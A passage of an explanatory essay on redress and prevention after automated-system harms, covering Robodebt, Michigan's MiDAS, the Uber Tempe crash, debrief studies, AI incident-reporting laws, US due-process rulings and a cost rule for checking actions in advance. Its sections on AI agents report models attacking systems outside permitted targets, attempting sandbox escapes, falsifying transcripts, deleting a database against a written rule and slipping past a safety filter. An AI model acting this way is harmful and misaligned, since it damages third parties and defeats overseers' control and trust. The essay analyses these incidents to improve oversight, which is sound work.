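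About 3,000 people shared the settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that they were due more than 100 per cent of what the agency had falsely claimed. The agency had also reversed many wrong findings and refunded money outside the lawsuit. But the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022), so those whose money it took earlier got nothing from the settlement, though they had waited longest.

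### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The fullest recent account of it in a court record is the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). (All amounts below are in Australian dollars.)

The Department of Human Services took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. But the benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights that followed. Averaging would assign them $1,000 for every fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden $13,000.

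The department then told people to explain the difference. If they couldn't, perhaps because they no longer had payslips from years before, it decided they owed a debt. It collected the money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials had reason to know the method was unreliable. A Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary of the later public inquiry describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. That same year, a government lawyer advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

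An explanation would have helped a great deal here, because "We divided your yearly income by 26" is easy to understand and tells the person exactly what to dispute. Some people did dispute it, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected this averaging in many decisions, but the government kept using it against everybody else. The inquiry later recommended that Australia's new tribunal publish important first-instance decisions on social security, so that one person's success could help others.

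A class action began in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. Victoria Legal Aid records that the government settled a year later, repaying the $751 million and adding $112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people. The compensation averages about $280 per person.

#### The royal commission

In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, nearly three years before it ended. At least three people are known to have killed themselves as a result of Robodebt, according to the BBC's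 *Robodebt*, and the commission was confident that there had been others.

The inquiry made public thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a plaintiff must show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew of or ignored the likely harm. In September 2024 two members of the class asked to reopen the first settlement. The government agreed in September 2025 to a new one, which provides up to $475 million in further compensation, and Justice Beach approved it in June 2026.

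The new claim never went to trial, so no court has decided which officials knew what. But Beach said the evidence was stronger for 2017 onwards, when the problems were already apparent.

#### Who gets what

| Claimant's position | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| The government collected an unlawful debt, or more than the person owed after recalculation | $1,750 without further proof |
| The person paid nothing, or no more than they owed after recalculation | $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss |
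| Either of these, with larger losses | An individual assessment, with up to $20,000 for distress and similar harm, and up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness |
| A debt contributed to the death of someone close to them, and they became psychiatrically ill as a result | An individual assessment |
| The person supplied their real income after a letter, and the government based the debt on that | Nothing |

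Individual assessments can also include further financial losses and uncapped damages for the way the government behaved.

The last row excludes people who may have endured considerable fear and trouble to answer a letter based on a faulty method. Beach thought this fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. After the royal commission, one woman told SBS (*'We're not bad people'*) that she had sent in the information, had her debt recalculated and borrowed money to pay it, so she could not claim compensation under the first settlement.

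To be paid, people whom the government had harmed through a form also had to register by completing another form. Only about 116,000 did, or 34 per cent of the class. The court drew no firm conclusion from this figure, but Beach noted that many class members plausibly struggle with any kind of officialdom. One objector pointed out that larger claims require evidence from a time when people were least able to afford a doctor or keep good records.

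### The cost of waiting

| | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions | October 2013 to August 2015 | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| Main compensation approved | January 2024 | June 2026, after a smaller settlement in 2021 |
| Time from the first decisions to that approval | More than 10 years | Almost 11 years |
| What money restored | The sums taken and something extra, for those eligible | The sums taken, and part of the further loss |
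| What it could not restore | Years of hardship and suspicion | Years of hardship and suspicion, and the lives of those who died |

Some Australians will wait even longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individually assessed claims. Those claims generally involve more serious harm, and by then the earliest debts will be about 13 years old.

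A refund is the easy part of a remedy, because the government knows how much it took. The cost of being without the money is harder to work out and can be larger. Suppose a government wrongly takes $2,000 from someone and returns it after four years. Interest at 5 per cent a year would add $431. But if the person had covered the gap with a credit card charging 20 per cent, and could pay nothing off, they would owe $2,147 in interest. Compensating them at 5 per cent would leave them more than $1,700 short.

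Other losses have no obvious price. A landlord who rejected a tenant because of a debt on their credit record will have let the flat to someone else, and a family can't get back the years it spent short of money. Poor health may outlast the debt. Nessel acknowledged this when a judge first approved the Michigan deal, saying that it "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval*).

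Rhys Cauzzo was 28 when he took his own life in January 2017. About ten weeks earlier, a debt collection company had begun pursuing him for $17,000. It sent him six letters and called him 13 times. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government later refunded the debt and reduced it to zero, which completely reversed the decision in its accounts.

The new settlement pays reasonable funeral expenses to the estates of people who died and lets those close to them claim for their own psychiatric illness, but it doesn't compensate for the loss of the life itself. Beach considered the settlement fair, but also said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering Robodebt had caused.

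Governments could at least stop losses from growing while a person contests a decision. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that staff generally not start or continue to collect a debt while someone is disputing it. It also recommended that departments disclose on their websites when they automate decisions, explain in plain language how the process works, and give people a clear path to a review. Even if the law doesn't require a hearing before the first deduction, a person who keeps their money during the dispute has much less to recover afterwards.

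### What acknowledgement gave people

Both governments had accused people of cheating as well as demanding money from them. MiDAS formally labelled claimants frauds, and Australian ministers promoted Robodebt as a crackdown on welfare cheats, although the royal commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule. A refund doesn't withdraw that accusation. The woman who had borrowed to pay her debt told SBS that people like her were not trying to cheat the government and "just need support when things might have gone wrong".

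The commission's report officially answered that accusation, and The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* describes that answer as the report's value to people who had complained for years without anyone listening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese apologised when the report came out and called the scheme a "gross betrayal", according to HR Career's *Robodebt report savages actions*. The apology was perhaps easy to make, since his opponents had run the scheme. The report probably mattered more, because it set out what officials had done and when they should have stopped.

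Jarrad Madgwick took his own life in 2019, aged 22, hours after telling his mother, Kathleen, that he would not receive a benefit because of a debt of just under $2,000. She wrote to the prime minister, Scott Morrison, and the government services minister, Stuart Robert, to ask about the debt. Neither replied. She told the royal commission that she had received "not even a 'sorry for your loss'", Riotact reported.

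She followed the hearings and pieced together how the scheme had worked and how eagerly the government had introduced it. She said she would finally be able to grieve for her son "without all this confusion in my mind". No payment had cleared up that confusion, and a private apology probably wouldn't have either, because she wanted to know what had happened. By the time she spoke, Morrison and Robert had both been required to answer questions about Robodebt in public.

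## Do reviews prevent the next harm?

People who want to know what happened often also want to be sure it won't happen to anyone else. A review can help prevent a repeat if it leads to changes, even when it comes too late for the people already harmed.

### Investigating without blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, applies much the same rule to transport accidents of all kinds, including road crashes. Its investigators look for causes and recommend changes, and federal law prohibits the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

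A company has less to fear from admitting mistakes to investigators if its opponents can't quote the report in court. The NTSB also lets the companies involved take part in the inquiry, so their engineers can help interpret the records. Investigators who aren't looking for someone to blame have less reason to stop at the first person who made a mistake. They can also ask why that person made the mistake and why nothing caught it.

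People in aviation also learn from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

However, the NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, and its inquiries don't protect anyone from prosecution. Both limits mattered after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

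### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

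| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it |
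| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her early enough, but each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

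Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently. During that second the system checked the hazard and the driver could take over, but the system didn't alert the driver. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. By simple arithmetic, braking at the system's limit starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 miles per hour, if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

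The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

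Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the tablet that controlled the system just before the crash. Records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip and nobody had touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes. Video showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The investigators needed records made at the time to check what she said, just as they would to check an AI agent's account of itself.

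The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

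Uber could have discovered some of this sooner. Cameras in its cars filmed the drivers, and in less than a year it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. But it seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked Vasquez's, although she had completed the same route 73 times. In autumn 2017, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

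### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had removed the delay, switched Volvo's emergency braking back on and made the system keep an object's tracked path when it reclassified the object. It had also put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

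These changes came almost a year before the NTSB published its report. Uber had run its own review and commissioned an outside one, and NTSB investigators had told the company about problems as they found them.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish building its formal safety management system. Uber expected that to take four to five years, but agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit a safety plan and to have experts review it before granting a permit, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same.

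The NTSB's other two recommendations asked the national road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to evaluate the assessments of their own safety that companies could choose to publish, and to make these assessments compulsory. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve safety. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but that duty begins only after a crash.

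In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported. Vasquez first faced a negligent homicide charge, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

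Punishing Vasquez may have deterred other safety drivers from watching television at work, but it did not fix the software. The NTSB's inquiry covered the software, the staffing and the state's rules, and Uber fixed much of what it controlled. The NTSB made much less progress where it depended on a regulator that disagreed with it.

### Debriefs in human teams

We can't tell from one crash whether reviews generally work, but researchers have run controlled studies of a simpler kind of review, called a debrief or after-action review. In a debrief, people who have just done a task discuss what happened and what to do differently.

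Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average compared with a control group. The standardised effect was d = 0.67, where

d = (average with debrief − average without) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average debriefed participant ahead of about 75 per cent of those who had no debrief. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) analysed 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations on various measures of training. By the same conversion, that puts the average debriefed participant ahead of about 79 per cent.

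Those are large effects for an inexpensive practice. But the studies vary a good deal, and ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of the evidence in one of the two analyses as only modest. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also count a review as a true debrief only if it aims at improvement rather than judgement, so we can't infer much about disciplinary hearings from their result. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews consistently worked better when people had an objective record of their performance, such as a video.

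This evidence applies fairly directly to the engineers and managers who run AI agents, but much less well to the agents themselves. An agent keeps a lesson only if someone builds it into the model or its instructions, whereas a person remembers the debrief. Every copy of the model can then have the lesson, without learning it one by one as people must. But retraining may fix the tested case without fixing similar ones, while a person can usually tell where else a lesson applies.

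### Retesting newer models

After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking exercise, Anthropic tested whether its newer models would do the same. It built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. It also gave the models ordinary programming jobs that they couldn't finish without breaking out of their sandbox.

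| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to break out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, which Anthropic ran 150 times, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, an unusually bad model. The sandbox results improved more steadily.

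Anthropic also replayed moments from the original transcripts with other models. In one, an internal research model had started attacking a neighbouring system. Opus 5 almost always went ahead with the attack, while Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time.

Anthropic is cautious about all these figures. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often real work creates the same conditions. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in these tests they were right. The tests might therefore overstate the harm the models would do to real targets, but they might also understate it, since Mythos 5 wrongly described real targets as simulated.

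Anthropic thinks biased reasoning declined because of training changes it had made independently, so the decline can't be credited to its review of the incidents. It had not been tracking the problem closely before that review.

The review changed how Anthropic tests its models. Before the incidents, it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means. It now runs such tests before releasing a model, along with tests of sandbox escapes and a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out that attack in simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests developers should look for training tasks that reward cheating.

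Old transcripts are also useful for testing safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic filter that can refuse an agent's proposed action. On the transcripts, it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's transcript looked too much like a normal exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow.

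### Explaining a failure and stopping one

To prevent harm, a review has to reach the right diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested diagnoses by acting on them. Canale and Soulis simulated the back office of an online shop, where AI agents issued refunds, sent emails and corrected stock records. They collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each, in which the agent had consistently failed.

Each test had five steps:

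1. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run and is told that it failed, but not why.
2. The diagnoser picks one step and writes one replacement action.
3. The researchers restore the simulation to the moment before that step and carry out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues on its own, five times over.
5. As a placebo, the researchers repeat the replay with the agent's original action.

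The placebo is important because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. The score is the share of continuations that succeed with the replacement minus the share that succeed with the original action.

In one run, an agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but had not sent a complete email about it. Most diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email, for a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five with the original refund, for a score of −60.

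Across all 62 runs, the 13 diagnosers averaged between 32 and 51 points. The differences were too small to rank them, and there were five failures that none of them correctly diagnosed.

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the same runs live, and four models did both jobs. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once and didn't know whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that had succeeded to see how often supervisors interfered unnecessarily.

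| Model | Score when diagnosing afterwards | Score when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of the five models at diagnosing failures but the weakest at stopping them. It was the only model with a statistically significant gap between the two skills (p = 0.002), so the experiment shows that a model can diagnose failures well and still be poor at stopping them, but it doesn't establish that this is common.

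GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early. In 81 per cent of its live interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy document, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. When it was given the outcome, it could choose the step where the mistake occurred. A company that wants a model to watch its agents should test the model on unfinished runs, because a model that writes good incident reports may still supervise poorly.

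These were small agents in one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single model. ReplayRCA also repairs the run that failed, so it doesn't show whether the same diagnosis would help with the next customer.

### Duties to report

Other companies and regulators can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities.

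| Law | Who must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
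| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Arguably since 2 August 2026, more safely from 2 December 2027 |

The start date of Article 73 is uncertain for the same reason as the start date of Article 86, on the right to an explanation. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

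Many incidents worth learning from fall outside these laws. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as thefts of models and losses of control that lead to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, and a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under European law. Anthropic's incidents probably don't meet California's definition either, because nobody was injured and Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The attack on Hugging Face might, since some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts.

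When a company reports an incident to the authorities, others don't necessarily learn from it. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 its emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary each year. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid. But an engineer at another company can learn far more from the NTSB's second-by-second account of the Tempe crash than from a count of incidents by type.

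### What a lesson depends on

Even a detailed and accurate review can prevent harm only if someone has a chance to apply its findings. Uber could fix its software because it still had a fleet of test cars and the money to improve them. After a catastrophe, investigators might have no such chance, and the organisations that needed the lesson might no longer exist.

A review can also help prevent the next harm only if the next case resembles the last one closely enough. In October 2023 a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its system then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The main technical lesson of Tempe was to predict better where pedestrians are going, but that doesn't help a car detect a person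 underneath it.

Finally, someone with the power to act has to know the lesson and want to use it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the attack on Hugging Face had missed the earlier warnings about message boards. Anthropic had published milder examples of biased reasoning in earlier models, such as Claude Fable 5 finding reasons to fix prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

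The NTSB keeps a public database of its recommendations, so outsiders can at least check what became of them. AI companies' reviews seem to have no equivalent. Anthropic has said it will make its monitors harder to mislead and expand its alignment training, but unless it reports its progress, customers can't easily find out whether it has done so.

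## When must the check come before the action?

Uber and Anthropic could use what they learned from their reviews because they still had cars to test and models to retrain. Those lessons do little for someone who has already lost a home or a database. For that person, it matters more whether anyone had to check the decision before it took effect. American courts have spent decades deciding when a government may act first and hear objections later.

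### A hearing before the loss

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually includes a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get this chance before their payments are stopped, in a hearing much like a trial. Otherwise, someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while they waited.

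George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968, asked for the same protection. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively decided that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but his payments stopped after July. He could still get a hearing, and back pay if he won, but people in his position waited more than a year for a decision.

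The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It assumed that he needed the money less than a welfare recipient would, because people can qualify for disability benefits whatever their income. Medical reports settled most cases, and doctors can present their findings in writing. The government would also have to pay for hearings and keep paying ineligible people until those hearings took place.

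The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who pursued their appeals as far as a hearing, 58.6 per cent won. Of all decisions to deny benefits, 12.2 per cent were reversed, or 3.3 per cent excluding mistakes that the agency corrected before the hearing stage, typically within two months. The 12.2 per cent doesn't include mistakes that nobody appealed.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture as well, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not necessarily recover the house.

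Eldridge did have some safeguards before his payments stopped, though. The agency gave him its reasons and a chance to reply, and a representative could have read the whole file for him. The Supreme Court relied on these safeguards, so the case doesn't support cutting off benefits without warning.

### When a later remedy is enough

In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), a Nebraska prison had lost hobby materials worth $23.50 that a prisoner had ordered by mail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his right to claim the money from the state afterwards was enough. A hearing beforehand was impossible because nobody knew the packages would go missing.

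The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) limited that rule. In 1981 someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, hurt and disoriented. He believed he was in heaven. He signed forms asking for admission to a state mental hospital, which kept him for five months as a "voluntary" patient without a hearing. He sued the staff, who argued that any mistake was a random breach of the state's rules, so he was entitled only to a claim for damages.

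By five votes to four, the Court let his case go ahead, without deciding whether he should win. The state could foresee that some mentally ill people would sign forms they didn't understand. The mistake could happen only at a known point, when staff handed over the forms, and the state had given those staff the power to admit patients and the duty to follow the proper procedure. In *Parratt*, by contrast, a prior safeguard would have been almost useless. The Court added that if a state can feasibly hold a hearing before taking property, it generally must, even if the owner could sue later.

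A company running an AI agent is in a similar position to the hospital. It can't predict which action will go wrong, but it knows that a database can disappear only when someone sends a delete command, so it can require a check before that command runs. These rulings bind governments, not private companies like PocketOS, but their reasoning applies just as well to companies.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in *Zinermon* that staff who had recklessly ignored one safeguard would probably ignore another. PocketOS's agent broke a written rule against destructive commands, so a second written rule might not have helped. Her objection applies much less to a technical block that the agent can't switch off.

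### An automated benefit cut

Suppose a state uses an AI system to compare records and stop welfare payments when it detects possible fraud. The state could send each person the reasons, give them two weeks to reply, and have an official read the reply before the payments stop.

The person may lose the money they need for rent and food, as in *Goldberg*. The risk of error also differs from that in Eldridge's case, where a doctor had examined him. One bad rule for matching names could affect thousands of people at once. A letter should help a lot with that kind of mistake, because the recipient can immediately say they never worked for the employer it names. But the letter has to reach them, and in Michigan many people said it had not.

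The government's side deserves serious consideration because checking first can be expensive. Suppose the system flags 10,000 households in a year and is wrong about 1,000. Reading every file at $30 each costs $300,000. Paying the 9,000 ineligible households $200 a week for two more weeks costs another $3.6 million. If the check catches every mistake, the state spends $3,900 for each household it protects, before counting any money it recovers from the ineligible ones.

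That is a lot of money, but an eviction could easily cost a family more, so the argument for checking first seems strong by these figures. It supports a letter and a human reader, but not necessarily a full hearing. The state couldn't rely on *Parratt* either, because the automated system is the state's own established procedure.

### Orders to stop a harm

A court can also check a private company's action in advance if somebody asks for an injunction, which is an order to do something or refrain from it. Courts usually award money after a harm, but when money could not make up for the harm, a judge can order the defendant to stop while the case continues.

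Under the US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff seeking such a preliminary order must show that they will probably win and probably suffer irreparable harm without it. The balance of hardship and the public interest must also favour the order. Environmental groups had tried to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure marine mammals. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme, a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. Even if the harm was likely, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it.

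An injunction might therefore stop a company that has announced it will publish patients' records. It is much less useful against an agent that makes a terrible mistake once in 10,000 actions, because nobody can show that the next action will probably be the bad one. A judge also can't intervene in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. Operators need their own rule for when to check actions like these in advance.

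### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple rule is to check an action first if

c < p × d × R

where c is the cost of the check, p the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the mistake, and R the loss that would remain after any repair. This resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, except that it leaves out any loss that someone can later reverse.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of 10,000 actions, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of mistakes, and each mistake causes a permanent loss of $50,000. The check is then worth

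0.0001 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $3

per action. A check that costs $1 is worthwhile and one that costs $5 is not. The cost has to include the delay, as well as any good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops.

Now suppose rollback recovers 95 per cent of the loss. Only $2,500 remains, and the value of the check falls to 15 cents. But rollback doesn't always work, so R should be an average over the cases where it works and those where it fails.

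| What happens after a mistake | Average loss after repair | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| No repair is possible | $50,000 | $3.00 |
| Rollback always recovers 95% | $2,500 | $0.15 |
| Rollback recovers 95% half the time and nothing otherwise | $26,250 | $1.58 |

In the last case, the $1 check is worthwhile again. An operator who assumes the backups work without testing them could easily make the wrong choice.

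It also helps to check only the actions most likely to be mistakes. Suppose an automatic filter picks out 1 per cent of actions, and these include 80 per cent of the mistakes. Each selected action then has a 0.8 per cent chance of being a mistake, and checking it is worth $240. That could justify even careful review by an expert, which would cost far more than it was worth if applied to every action.

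### Where the calculation fails

Applying the rule requires a figure for the loss, and some losses don't have a sensible one. If an agent controls equipment that could kill thousands of people, someone might call the possible loss unlimited. Under the rule, even a tiny chance of error would then justify checking every action without limit.

A check may also be inadequate for such an action. The reviewer in the example misses 40 per cent of mistakes, which is tolerable when each costs $50,000 but not when one could destroy a city. It is better to ask whether the agent should be able to take the action at all. A company can keep the agent away from the equipment without estimating what the damage would cost.

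The probability of a mistake can be just as hard to estimate. If an agent has completed 1,000 actions without a serious mistake, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of serious mistakes is still about 0.3 per cent, by the common statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. With the other figures unchanged, a check could be worth anything from almost nothing to $90 per action. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without a serious mistake.

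Even that holds only if later conditions resemble those in the trial. An update to the model, a new tool or an attacker can suddenly change the error rate. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake, so 1,000 agents may all fail on the same day.

### Approvals, delays and limits

The most direct check is to have a person approve an action before it takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends asking for approval immediately before changes that are hard to reverse, because asking about every click would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Before a flight is booked, the screen should show the exact itinerary, the travellers, the final price and the cancellation terms. These details should come from the airline's records, because a summary written by the agent may reflect a misunderstanding that the person then approves.

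Public descriptions of agents seldom explain such checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined a sample of 63 papers and other documents and found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools, but only six made clear where a check came before a consequential action, and only two clearly described recovery. One person did most of the classifying. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish, so these counts are evidence about disclosure, not about how many agents lack checks.

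A delay lets an action go ahead provisionally. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours. Delays suit actions that are usually right and seldom urgent. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. A delay is useless if nobody receives a notice, so the notice should go to someone other than the agent.

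A limit on spending or scope works without anyone watching at the time. If the agent in the example could lose at most $1,000, checking an action would be worth only 6 cents, and the company could require approval only for anything larger. The limit has to cover the total as well as each step, or the agent could make 60 payments of $900.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, similarly argues that a person may approve 47 steps, each reasonable, without ever approving the result. Huang therefore favours tools that have the user approve a description of the finished work before the agent starts. This works well for software with a clear purpose, but less well for research, where part of the task is to find out what the result should be.

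In a staged rollout, a company starts with a few users and has a person approve every action, then relaxes the checks as evidence accumulates. This is the best approach when the error rate is unknown, provided that somebody has decided in advance what result would stop the expansion. Otherwise the company can mistake a run of good luck for evidence that it is safe to expand.

Two other measures must be in place before the action, even though people mostly use them afterwards. One is naming a person who is responsible for the agent and has the authority to stop it. The other is starting to keep records before the agent starts work, since an investigator can't recover reasoning that nobody saved.

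### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

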